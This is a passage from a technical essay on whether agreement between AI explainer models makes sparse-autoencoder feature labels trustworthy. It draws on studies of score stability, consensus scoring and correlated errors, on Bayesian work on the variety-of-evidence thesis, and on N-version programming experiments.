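Van der Ben and colleagues had Google's Gemini Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini label the same features in two subject models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. For each feature, both explainers received the ten passages on which it was most active. Gemini Flash then scored all the labels. In another experiment, the researchers kept one explainer and changed the passages. Five times, they drew ten passages at random from the 100 that activated the feature most and obtained a new label and new scores.

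To summarise the results they used the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between features, and σ²_within is the variance among one feature's scores under different conditions. The ICC is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the explainer changes, and about 0 if a feature's two scores are no more alike than the scores of two different features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values above 0.75 as good and values below 0.5 as poor.

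| What changed | Subject model | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Pythia-160M | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Explainer | Apertus-8B | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Draw of passages | Pythia-160M | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.35 |
| Draw of passages | Apertus-8B | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.16 |

Features that scored well in detection with Gemini's labels usually scored well with GPT-4o mini's too. Simulation scores depended more on the explainer, and fuzzing scores were too erratic to support a conclusion. A feature's simulation score on one draw of passages did not predict its score on the next.

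The two experiments can't show whether the passages an explainer reads matter more than which explainer reads them. Both labels were scored on the same test when the explainer changed, but each new draw of passages changed the test as well as the label, and the test seems to have caused much of the variation in scores. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore attribute the variation in scores to the test passages rather than the labels.

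The average scores support this explanation. Over all the Pythia features, the mean simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. For Apertus they were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, which puts the draws in the same order. The two models have different features, so the luck of which passages were drawn for particular features is very unlikely to explain the match. Something common to each draw, perhaps the way the software arranged the test, probably moved all the scores together. The simulation scores would still be unreliable with these shifts removed. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations puts the corrected ICC at about 0.1 for Pythia and lower for Apertus.

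Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much each choice contributes to the variation in scores. The explainer accounted for 5% to 11%, depending on the model and the type of score. For simulation and detection, the text collection and the draw together accounted for 63% to 88%. These shares are approximate because the researchers varied only one choice at a time. Some also differ between the paper's text and its table.

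When a researcher compares a panel of explainers, a higher score for one explainer's label means little unless both labels were tested on the same passages. It is still unknown how much the labels themselves depend on the explainer and how much on the passages it is shown. Measuring this would require giving the explainer new passages while keeping the test the same.

For some features, the choice of passages changes the label's meaning. The same explainer labeled one Pythia feature as being about bacteria and infection when the passages came from a general text collection, and about computer viruses when they came from code. A second developer's model that read only the code would presumably have written about computer viruses too, so any panel of explainers is limited by the passages its members share.

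### Similar scores with different labels

Explainers can write different labels and still have a high ICC. One Apertus feature received four labels from four text collections: headings and introductory sections, physical properties of objects, attribution of statements, and assembly language code. Their detection scores were 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65, so nobody could tell from the scores that the labels differed. Each label was tested on text from its own collection, so each may describe part of what the feature does.

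The ICC also gives little information about which features score highest. The paper's overlap figures imply that only one of the ten Pythia features with the best detection scores under Gemini's labels was also in the top ten under GPT-4o mini's. For Apertus, the number was three. Ties probably explain part of this, since every detection score the paper gives for an individual feature is a multiple of 0.05, so the top ten must be picked from many equal scores. Still, a researcher who uses detection to choose the best-explained features could get a largely different set after switching explainers.

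Gemini Flash scored both its own labels and GPT-4o mini's, which could have biased the comparison. There is no obvious sign that it did, since GPT-4o mini's labels had slightly higher average simulation scores on both models (0.75 versus 0.74 on Pythia, and 0.71 versus 0.67 on Apertus).

### Why similar wording is a poor measure of agreement

Van der Ben and colleagues measured agreement between labels directly, by converting each label into an embedding and computing the similarity between pairs. Labels by different explainers had an average similarity of 0.85 for Pythia and 0.84 for Apertus. The averages were 0.89 and 0.88 for labels by the same explainer from different draws, and 0.94 and 0.95 for paraphrases of the same label.

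On this measure, changing the explainer alters a label more than changing the passages does, the opposite of what the scores suggest. Some of the difference may be style, because GPT-4o mini tends to write longer labels and an embedding can register length and phrasing as well as meaning. The passages were also all drawn from each feature's 100 strongest, which may closely resemble one another.

A more serious problem is that labels with unrelated meanings also get high similarity scores. For another Apertus feature, the four text collections produced labels about titles and headings, the ends of phrases, passive constructions, and assembly language. According to the paper, these labels have no obvious concept in common, yet their similarity was 0.81, only 0.03 below the average for two developers' explainers on the same model. A researcher who counted any similarity above 0.8 as agreement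 would accept most pairs of labels, including these. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same weakness in the *Artificial Hivemind* comparison.

The consensus score in *DECODE* avoids part of this problem, because Kim and colleagues compare groups of similar phrases instead of whole labels. If an explainer's label has p phrases, each phrase has weight 1/p, so a wordy label counts no more than a short one. For a panel of three, a group k that contains phrases from E_k explainers has the score

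S_k = (E_k − 1)/2 × (total weight of its phrases),

and the consensus score for the feature is the sum of the group scores divided by three. A phrase that only one explainer wrote adds nothing, because E_k − 1 is then zero.

This formula can penalise the best label. Suppose Llama describes the apology feature with two phrases, "apologies to customers" and "refusals of requests", while GPT and Gemini write only "apologies to customers". The apology group contains all three explainers and has a total weight of 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5, so its score is 2.5. The refusal group scores 0, so the consensus is 2.5/3, or about 0.83. If Llama had also left out the refusals, the consensus would have been 1. Accepting the labels with the highest consensus would therefore select the version in which all three explainers left out the refusals.

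### Consensus and expert judgment

Kim and colleagues compared labels from three explainers that had not all received the same inputs. Llama received 20 passages per feature, five from each quarter of the range of activation strengths. The study took existing GPT and Gemini labels from Neuronpedia, where the explainers had received different inputs. When the labels disagree, the cause may therefore be the explainer or the passages. Agreement may be slightly stronger evidence than if all three had read the same passages, but the study wasn't designed to measure that.

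Llama's double role as explainer and scorer further complicates the result. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model may favour its own labels, but argue that the risk is smaller here because the scorer classifies texts rather than rating the labels. That seems reasonable for deliberate or stylistic preference, but Llama may still interpret its own phrasing more accurately than other models' phrasing.

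Three researchers with experience in interpretability then each reached a final verdict by hand on between 85 and 106 features. They could decide that a feature was well explained, that its labels missed a pattern in the wording or in the context, that it had no coherent pattern ("noisy"), or that it split one concept arbitrarily with another feature. Software extended these verdicts to the rest of the 16,384 features, giving estimates between 45% and 51% for the share that were well explained.

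The main text doesn't report how well the consensus score alone predicts these verdicts. The nearest comparison evaluates automatic scores on a reference set of 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors each labelled this set, and the author made the final decision after reading Claude's reasons. Results are given as macro-F1, the average across the five categories of a score that combines how completely and how precisely a method identifies each one. A perfect result is 1. A rule based on default thresholds scored 0.36. The three experts individually scored between 0.37 and 0.41, including the verdicts that software had extended, and their pooled judgments scored 0.62.

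The thresholds wrongly classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained. This matters for the safeguard because a label can apparently score well enough to pass even when a careful reader finds no coherent pattern.

The reference set also contains the nearest thing to a count of shared omissions. For 27 of the 233 features (12%), the verdict was that the labels had missed a pattern. The procedure reserves this verdict for patterns that a user can see in the passages but not in the explainers' phrases, so all three explainers should have missed them. If the explainers erred independently and equally often, each would have had to miss a pattern on about half of the features to produce that many joint omissions. They may well have missed that many, because the system deliberately selected some ambiguous features for review. Calculating φ from this figure would require each explainer's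 own error rate.

Two features show why neither the explainers' consensus nor a single expert's judgment can be assumed correct. For feature 582, one expert found no pattern in the passages and took a candidate explanation from the explainers' consensus, "careful examination of records". The expert then reread the passages, found several that didn't fit, and rejected the explanation. For feature 10,361, the consensus was "missing". Another expert searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels, but later noticed expressions such as "citation omitted" and accepted the labels. The explainers appear to have been wrong about feature 582 and right about feature 10,361.

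The second expert had read the consensus before the passages, and reversed two other verdicts in the same way. Kim and colleagues describe this as anchoring and recommend that people form their own interpretation first. Anchoring also limits what comparing the consensus with expert judgment can prove. The experts relied mainly on the consensus to understand features, and the people and the model that built the reference set saw the same display, so their agreement with the explainers partly reflects what they had just read.

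### Testing labels with another developer's model

A researcher can have one developer's model use a label written by another developer's model to predict where the feature is active, rather than comparing the two models' labels. The researcher then checks the predictions against the recorded activations, so two models that share a misconception about the feature would still fail the test if the test passages expose it.

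In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Qwen and Mistral exchanged labels in this way for eight subject models. The score is the probability that the tester ranks a passage that activates the feature above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows scores averaged over the eight models, using 100 randomly chosen features per model from standard SAEs.

| Inactive passages in the test | Qwen explains, Mistral tests | Mistral explains, Qwen tests |
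|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Chosen because a similar feature is active | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Labels written by one developer's model are evidently useful to another's. Against random passages, the pairing in which Qwen wrote the explanations did better on all eight models. On the harder test, the difference between the pairings nearly disappeared. The Qwen pairing's small advantage apparently came from distinguishing a feature from unrelated text rather than from its neighbours.

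The pairing mattered more for some unusual features. Among the 100 features whose removal most harmed GPT-2's predictions, Qwen's labels scored 0.47 when Mistral tested them, slightly worse than guessing, while Mistral's labels scored 0.67 when Qwen tested them. Both the explainer and the tester changed between the two scores, so either could be responsible for the difference. Having each model also test its own labels would help separate the two effects, because both models would then have tested each set of labels.

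To evaluate their own explainer, He and colleagues collected Neuronpedia labels written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini. The labels describe features from two layers in each of three subject models. The same tester, a later OpenAI model called GPT-5.4 mini, carried out all the evaluations. One measure, *generative accuracy*, is how reliably texts written from a label activate the feature.

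On one Gemma-2-9b layer, Claude's labels scored 49.4%, GPT-5's 49.3% and GPT-4o mini's 27.8%. On five of the six layers, GPT-5's score was closer to Claude's than to that of GPT-4o mini, an older model from the same company as GPT-5. An explainer's capability therefore seems to affect its score more than its developer does, as it did for how often models gave the same wrong answers on the Helm leaderboard.

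However, Claude and GPT-5 have similar average success rates, which don't show whether they fail on the same features. With rates near 49%, the two could succeed on exactly the same half of the features, in which case a second explainer would add nothing. They could also succeed on almost entirely different halves, so that a second explainer would cover nearly all the features the first had missed. He et al. must have had results for individual features to compute the averages, so the same experiment could have distinguished these cases.

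### Vague labels fit many features

Explainers can also agree because their labels are vague. He et al. give the example of a Gemma-2-9b feature that responds to the Dart programming language. Neuronpedia's default label described coding syntax and elements of web development. A text written from that label, about buttons in an HTML page, did not activate the feature at all, while a text written from a label that mentioned Dart and its core library activated it strongly.

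If two more explainers had written "programming code" and "software instructions", a panel would have agreed. The panel would probably also agree on similar labels for features that respond to HTML, Python or installation commands. None of these labels would be quite false, but a researcher couldn't use them to tell the features apart. A panel can therefore agree more often by writing broader labels, without providing any more information about the features.

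*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a harder test of the kind that *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* proposes. On that test, the average score fell from between 0.76 and 0.79 to 0.68. Much of what the labels conveyed identified a general area but not the particular feature.

Generating texts from a label also catches vague labels, because a text about "programming" will seldom mention Dart. But it tends to miss labels that are too narrow. A text written from "apologies in customer-service emails" would activate the apology feature strongly, so the label would score well even though it omits refusals. Detection across the whole range of activation strengths can expose that omission, but it misses vague labels if the inactive passages are random. A researcher who wants to know whether an agreed label is correct therefore needs both tests.

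Even an exact label can be hard to recognise without looking at other features. An expert in *DECODE* found a Gemma feature active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which a second feature covered. Explainers that saw only the first feature's active passages could all reasonably write "words beginning with 'sta'", and nothing in those passages would draw attention to the exception.

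### An experiment with known answers

These studies measure how stable scores are, how similar labels are and how useful labels are for prediction, but not shared error. Measuring shared error requires features whose meaning is known in advance. Researchers already use such features to evaluate SAEs, and the same approach would work for labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Chanin (2026) found several SAE benchmarks failed to track how well SAEs had recovered the known features.

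An explainer usually receives only passages, marked tokens and activation strengths, so a researcher could generate this data from a written rule instead of a neural network. The rule would then be the correct label. For example, one rule might assign strength 10 to apologies and 4 to refusals, in texts where people have marked both. Another might cover every word that begins with "sta" except "state". The researcher could include the features most likely to mislead explainers, such as those that have weak secondary meanings, have exceptions or depend on distant context.

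The experiment should vary the explainers and the passages separately. Six explainers, two from each of three developers, could each label 300 planted features four times, using a different set of passages each time. Two sets could follow the same sampling rule, one could come from another text collection, and one could cover a different range of activation strengths. That would require 7,200 labels, far fewer than the millions researchers have already generated. Kohli's estimates for judges settled after 200 to 300 questions, so 300 features should be enough for a first result.

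A grader must then decide which labels are right. Each rule has known parts, so the grader can record which parts a label includes and what it wrongly adds. This is much easier than explaining the feature, but a grader from the same family as an explainer might still accept that explainer's mistakes, so people should check a sample. Once every label is marked right or wrong, the researcher can calculate φ for three kinds of pairs.

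| Pair of labels | Possible causes of shared errors |
|---|---|
| Different explainers, same passages | Misleading passages, habits common to all explainers, hard features |
| Same explainer, different passages | That explainer's own habits, habits common to all explainers, hard features |
| Different explainers, different passages | Habits common to all explainers, hard features |

If φ falls when different explainers receive different passages, the passages caused part of the shared error. If φ is higher for one explainer with two sets of passages than for two explainers with two sets, the explainer's tendencies caused part of the shared error, and using a second model removes that part. Comparing pairs of explainers from one developer with pairs from two would show whether the second model needs to come from another developer. The current safeguard can't remove any correlation that remains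 when both the explainer and the passages change.

The researcher would also need to measure how often two explainers make the same mistake. Two labels that both omit refusals make the same mistake, even if their wording differs. Suppose two explainers are each wrong on 90 of the 300 features and both wrong on 51, which gives a φ of 0.38. If they make the same mistake on 40 of the 51, they agree on 211 features and are wrong on 19% of those. If they make the same mistake on only 5, they agree on 176 and are wrong on 3%. Having people label the same planted features from the same passages would provide a baseline, since some passages would mislead any reader.

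A partial version is possible on real features, because it is known whether the feature is active in each test passage. A researcher can have two testers predict this for the same passages, each using a different explainer's label, and count how often both are wrong. The Qwen and Mistral experiment nearly has this form, and if both models made predictions on the same passages, its stored predictions might be enough. The count would include testers' mistakes in applying good labels, and it would miss any omission in the labels that the passages don't cover.

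Planted features are also limited, because people can only plant meanings they can put into words. Some real features may not match any human category, and explainers might share more errors on those than on planted ones. A low φ on planted features would therefore be encouraging but not conclusive. A high φ would show that explainers make the same errors together even when a simple correct label exists.

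## How much an agreement should move belief when explainers are partly dependent

If two explainers erred independently and spread their errors evenly over ten wrong labels, a label they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. Real explainers probably err together more often than that, and finding out how much more often will require an experiment with planted features. Until then, figures from other tasks give an idea of how far the 98% could fall and which kind of dependence would lower it most.

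### Two explainers with correlated errors

Suppose again that each explainer writes the correct label with probability p = 0.7 and a wrong one with probability q = 0.3. Let the error correlation φ be 0.39, as Kohli found for language models acting as judges. By the definition of φ, correlation adds the same amount, φ × p × q, to the probability that both are right and to the probability that both are wrong:

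φ × p × q = 0.39 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.082

P(both right) = 0.7² + 0.082 = 0.572

P(both wrong) = 0.3² + 0.082 = 0.172

P(only one right) = 1 − 0.572 − 0.172 = 0.256

Two explainers that are both right agree. Two that are both wrong agree only if they write the same wrong label. If that happens 60% of the time, as it did for wrong answers on the Helm leaderboard, then

P(same wrong label) = 0.172 × 0.6 = 0.103

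P(right, given that they agree) = 0.572 / (0.572 + 0.103) ≈ 0.85.

If wrong labels coincide only 10% of the time,

P(same wrong label) = 0.172 × 0.1 = 0.017

P(right, given that they agree) = 0.572 / (0.572 + 0.017) ≈ 0.97.

The table repeats the calculation for other values. Each entry is the probability that an agreed label is right.

| | Wrong labels coincide 10% of the time | 60% | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
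| φ = 0 (independent failures) | 98% | 90% | 84% |
| φ = 0.39 | 97% | 85% | 77% |
| φ = 1 (wrong on exactly the same features) | 96% | 80% | 70% |

Whether the explainers give the same wrong label matters more here than whether they are wrong about the same features. Two explainers that were wrong about exactly the same features would still be right 96% of the time when they agreed, as long as their wrong labels seldom matched.

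The same numbers determine how far the second explainer's agreement should move belief in the first one's label. If the first label is right, the second explainer agrees with probability 0.572/0.7 = 0.82. If the first label is wrong, and two wrong labels match 60% of the time, the second explainer agrees with probability 0.103/0.3 = 0.34. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the label is right by 0.82/0.34, or about 2.4. If two wrong labels match 10% of the time, it multiplies them by about 14.

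Both inputs come from other tasks, and nobody has established such figures for feature labels. The coincidence rate varies widely between tasks. An agreed label would be right 89% of the time at the 42% rate found on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 79% of the time at the 87% rate that *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports.

The borrowed values are at least consistent with one another for quizzes. Kim, Garg and colleagues estimate that, on Helm, an average pair of models from different companies agreed on 69% of all questions and gave the same wrong answer to 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. A rough calculation from these averages implies that each model was right about 71% of the time, that φ was about 0.40, and that the answers they agreed on were right about 86% of the time.

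The measure behind that 24% is more useful than φ for judging a panel, because it rises both when models fail together and when their wrong answers match. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* uses the same kind of measure. For the two imaginary pairs of explainers with φ = 0.39, the measure would be 24% for the pair whose wrong labels coincide 60% of the time and 4% for the pair whose wrong labels coincide 10% of the time.

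### What a disagreement shows

If two labels exclude each other, at least one explainer has made a mistake, however correlated the explainers are, but two identical labels can both be wrong. Sasahara and colleagues point out that a panel whose members are all wrong looks exactly like one whose members are all right. They simulated fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time on a question with two options. All fourteen are wrong about once in twenty million questions if their errors are independent, and about once in 66 if their errors are strongly correlated.

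Dependence does affect how many errors disagreement reveals. For the pair with φ = 0.39 and a 60% coincidence rate, the second explainer disagrees with about two thirds of the first one's wrong labels and repeats the rest. At a 10% coincidence rate, it disagrees with 94% of them. In both cases it also disagrees with 18% of the first explainer's correct labels, so a disagreement is a reason to check a label but not enough to discard it. When the two disagree at the 60% rate, each explainer's label is right 39% of the time, and both are wrong 21% of the time.

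A researcher can use disagreements to put a lower limit on the error rate without knowing the correct labels. This pair would disagree on about 32% of features. At least one label is wrong in every disagreement, so the two error rates must add up to at least 32%, and their average must be at least 16%. The true average is 30%. Agreement doesn't put an upper limit on the error rate, because two explainers could agree on every feature and be wrong about all of them.

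All of this assumes that the two labels exclude each other, but many pairs don't. For the apology feature, "apologies" and "refusals" are both correct but incomplete. A real example may be the Pythia feature that one explainer described as bacteria in one text collection and computer viruses in another.

Labels may also differ only in breadth. Every passage that fits "apologies in customer-service emails" also fits "apologies", so the two labels make different predictions only about apologies elsewhere, such as in a letter to a friend. A researcher can write such a letter, run the subject model on it and see whether the feature becomes active. If it does, the narrow label is wrong about the letter, and if it doesn't, the broad one is, though either label may still be partly right about the feature. The researcher has to decide in advance how strong an activation counts as active, because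 a very weak one could otherwise be used to support either label.

If two labels apply to exactly the same passages, they differ only in wording. Software that counts them as a disagreement would then report an error that may not exist.

### The variety-of-evidence thesis

The safeguard rests on what philosophers call the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, which holds that more varied evidence for a hypothesis confirms it more strongly than less varied evidence (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001, *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*). On this view, two explainers that agree should count for more than one explainer that gives the same label twice.

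The thesis seems obvious, but the same two philosophers found that it can fail. Their model appears in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* and in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. A source is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or a randomiser that says "yes" with probability a whether or not the hypothesis is true. Nobody knows which kind of source they have. Suppose that two reports both say "yes", and let L be the probability of getting those reports if the hypothesis is false, divided by their probability if it is true. The smaller L is, the more the reports confirm the hypothesis. In a slightly simplified version of the model,

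one source, asked twice: L = a²(1 − r) / (r + a²(1 − r))

two independent sources: L = a²(1 − r)² / (r + a(1 − r))².

Take a hypothesis that starts at 50%, with r = 0.2 and a = 0.2. One "yes" raises it to 69%. A second "yes" raises it to 84% if it comes from an independent source, but to 88% if it comes from the same source. A randomiser would rarely say "yes" twice, so the repetition suggests that the source is reliable. The probability that it is reliable rises from 20% to 38% after the first report and to 76% after the second. With two independent sources, each has only a 46% probability of being reliable after both say "yes".

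Asking one source twice gives stronger evidence than asking two independent sources whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than one half. Bovens and Hartmann describe this as a balance between two effects. If the source is already fairly trustworthy (high r), a repeated "yes" can add little to that trust, so independence matters more. If an unreliable source would rarely say "yes" (low a), a repeated "yes" is stronger evidence that the source is reliable.

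The calculation for two explainers shows a similar reversal. Suppose each is right only 30% of the time and, when both are wrong, their labels match 10% of the time. An agreed label is then right 65% of the time if φ = 0, 75% if φ = 0.39 and 81% if φ = 1. Explainers that succeed on the same few features agree mostly on those features, because their wrong labels rarely match. If the rate at which wrong labels match stays fixed, a higher φ makes agreement more reliable when explainers are right less than half the time and less reliable when they are right more than half the time.

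### Sources that repeat their mistakes

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science seldom behave like randomisers. In 2011 the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that appeared to travel faster than light. Physicists suspected a fault that would distort every run in the same way, so repeating the experiment and getting the same result would have convinced few of them.

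Claveau therefore replaces the randomiser with a source that always gives the same answer. With probability a, an unreliable source always answers "yes", and otherwise it always answers "no". A second report from the same source then adds no evidence. In the numerical example, it leaves the probability of the hypothesis at 69%, while a report from a second independent source still raises it to 84%. Two independent sources now always confirm the hypothesis more than two reports from one source, provided the sources have some chance of being reliable. For two explainers, the single-source case corresponds to φ = 1 with wrong labels that always coincide. An agreed label is then right 70% of the time, no more often than one explainer's label.

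Most real sources are only partly independent. Another experiment, ICARUS, tested OPERA's result with the same neutrino beam but a different detector, so it could reveal a fault in OPERA's detector but not one in the beam. Similarly, comparing explainers from two developers that read the same passages can reveal a fault in one explainer but not one in the passages.

Claveau represents such cases by letting the degree of independence vary from 0 (two sources that are always in the same state) to 1 (full independence). More independence usually strengthens confirmation, but not always. If an unreliable source would nearly always answer "yes", a second "yes" can make it more likely that both sources share that bias, and so lower the probability of the hypothesis.

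These exceptions arise only when the probability that a source is reliable is below about 18%, and they can be very small. For instance, with r = 0.05, a = 0.9 and a hypothesis that starts at 50%, two positive reports raise its probability to 51.4% at independence 0, 51.2% at 0.2 and 52.8% at 1. Claveau suggests one could read the result as a warning against very weak sources rather than a refutation of the thesis.

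In *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, Landes (2020) argues that Claveau's way of measuring partial independence is inconsistent. The exceptions disappear with a simpler measure. But Landes doesn't consider the thesis vindicated, because it still fails in other models, including Bovens and Hartmann's.

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, find that more varied evidence can confirm a hypothesis less strongly, even when the sources are probably reliable. They distinguish varying the source from varying the aspect of the hypothesis it reports on. For a panel of explainers, this is roughly the difference between changing the explainer and changing the passages. When they compare full sharing with full independence, changing the source always strengthens confirmation, whether or not the aspect also changes, but changing only the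 aspect can weaken it.

One of their examples can be applied to the apology feature. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the feature also responds to refusals. If it does, a set of passages has a 25% chance of showing this; if it doesn't, the chance is 1%. Each explainer has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one reports refusals 25% of the time regardless of what it reads. If two independent explainers both report refusals, the probability that the feature responds to them rises to 85% when they read the same passages, but only to 79% when they read separate sets. Two separate sets would seldom both contain the evidence, so agreement makes it more plausible that the explainers report refusals regardless of what they read.

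A researcher can largely avoid this problem by checking whether the passages contain refusals. The result is therefore a good reason to read the passages before counting the agreement as evidence, but only a weak objection to giving explainers separate passages. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

### Which assumptions fit explainers

Claveau's stuck source is often the better description of one explainer asked the same question repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports an experiment in which students asked OpenAI's models difficult science questions, repeating each one 50 times. GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time, and only 52% of the time when at least 80% of its answers matched. Agreement was a better sign of accuracy for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned in writing, where the figure rose from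 58% to 72%. Some of its errors evidently varied between attempts, as Bovens and Hartmann assume. The small gain for GPT-4.1 supports consulting a different model over asking the same one again.

Explainers are probably reliable enough to avoid the exceptions Claveau found. The experts in *DECODE* judged about half of the features well explained, which is far above 18%, although the share could be much lower for unusually difficult features. But about half is also close to the 50% at which the effect of φ on agreement changes direction, so without better accuracy figures, a researcher can't tell whether agreement is more or less reliable when explainers succeed and fail on the same features.

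Assuming perfect reliability fits explainers less well, since even a good explainer sometimes mislabels a feature. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) models reliable sources that sometimes err and unreliable ones that report "yes" too often, which is closer to how explainers behave. According to Landes, the variety of evidence thesis fails in some cases in this model too. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, conclude that the importance of consistent results depends on how one models unreliability. To judge how much agreement between explainers should count, we therefore need to know what they write when they are wrong.

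All these models also assume that a report is either "yes" or "no", but an explainer chooses among countless labels. The probability a that an unreliable explainer writes a particular label therefore depends on the label. It may be high for "programming code", which an explainer could write about almost any technical text, and is surely low for "the Dart programming language". In Claveau's model with r = 0.7, one report multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by about 6 if a = 0.5 and by about 230 if a = 0.01. A second independent report multiplies the odds by the same factor again. Agreement on a specific label should therefore move belief much more than agreement on a vague one, though the specific label may still end up less probable because it starts from lower odds.

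Researchers could estimate how often explainers fall back on the same labels by giving them randomly chosen passages with random words marked as active. No label would be correct, so any explainers that agreed would be agreeing on a wrong one. This control would need few resources and no set of correct labels. However, it would miss errors caused by real but unrepresentative examples.

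## Which differences between explainers produce different errors

A second explainer is most useful if it makes different errors from the first, but choosing one from a different developer doesn't guarantee that. Software engineers faced the same problem with *N-version programming*, in which several people write the same program separately, a computer runs every version on each input, and the majority output is used. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

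Some engineers also used a second version of a program to save work in testing. If both versions gave the same output, the engineers assumed it was correct instead of working out the right answer by hand. Researchers who trust a label because two explainers agree on it reason the same way.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program read simulated radar data and calculated whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and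 Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which they had good reason to trust.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

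Programs from different universities still failed on some of the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all of them.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. The specification required a check for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. They made this mistake without copying each other because the analysis was easy to leave incomplete, much as it is easy to describe the apology feature without mentioning refusals. In other cases, programs failed together because seemingly unrelated faults affected the same inputs.

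The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise. In their own study of six programs in six languages, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that this study had compared faults in the code without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. They added that a NASA-led group had since collected the same kind of data on 20 other programs and reached the same conclusion.

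The reply gives one side's account, but later assessments support its main point. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely high reliability that life-critical software needs. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the field by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), calls the assumption of independence untenable. It also finds clear evidence that several versions are somewhat more reliable than one, but no agreement on how much more.

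Knight and Leveson counted a system failure whenever a majority of programs failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that only similar errors produce a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when it needs one has also failed. That is true of a flight computer, but a researcher can leave a feature unlabelled when explainers disagree, so Joseph's objection matters more for labels than it did for missiles. Swedish railways handled disagreement between two programs in a similar way, by turning the signals red. The figure of 1,255 is therefore the number of times programs failed together. If some of their wrong outputs differed, they agreed on a wrong answer fewer times than that.

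### Why separate work fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their authors have no contact. Imagine everyone who might have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of these people whose programs would fail on it. Two programs picked at random then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

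P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² would be the probability that both programs fail if their failures were independent. The variance Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies from input to input. The two programs fail independently only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard.

For explainers, θ(x) is the proportion of a certain kind of explainer that would mislabel feature x. Suppose these explainers mislabel half of the features 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Each explainer is then wrong on 30% of features overall, and

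P(both wrong) = (0.1² + 0.5²) / 2 = 0.13

P(both wrong, if independent) = 0.3² = 0.09.

The difference, 0.04, is the variance of difficulty. Dividing it by 0.21 gives an error correlation φ of about 0.19. Difficulty would have to vary more to produce the 0.39 that Kohli found among judges, for example if explainers mislabeled half of the features about 1% of the time and the other half about 59% of the time.

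In this model, a second developer's explainer that tends to make errors on the same features is just another draw from the same population. The model is more useful for understanding the problem than for measuring it because the quantities it needs are difficult to estimate, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out.

### Methods that find different features hard

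Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. If method A fails on input x with probability θ_A(x) and method B with probability θ_B(x), then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance now takes the place of the variance and, unlike the variance, can be negative. It is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other.

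Suppose explainers using method B reverse the error rates in the earlier example, mislabeling the easy half of the features 50% of the time and the hard half 10% of the time. On every feature, the probability that both explainers are wrong is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. They fail together less often than two independent explainers would.

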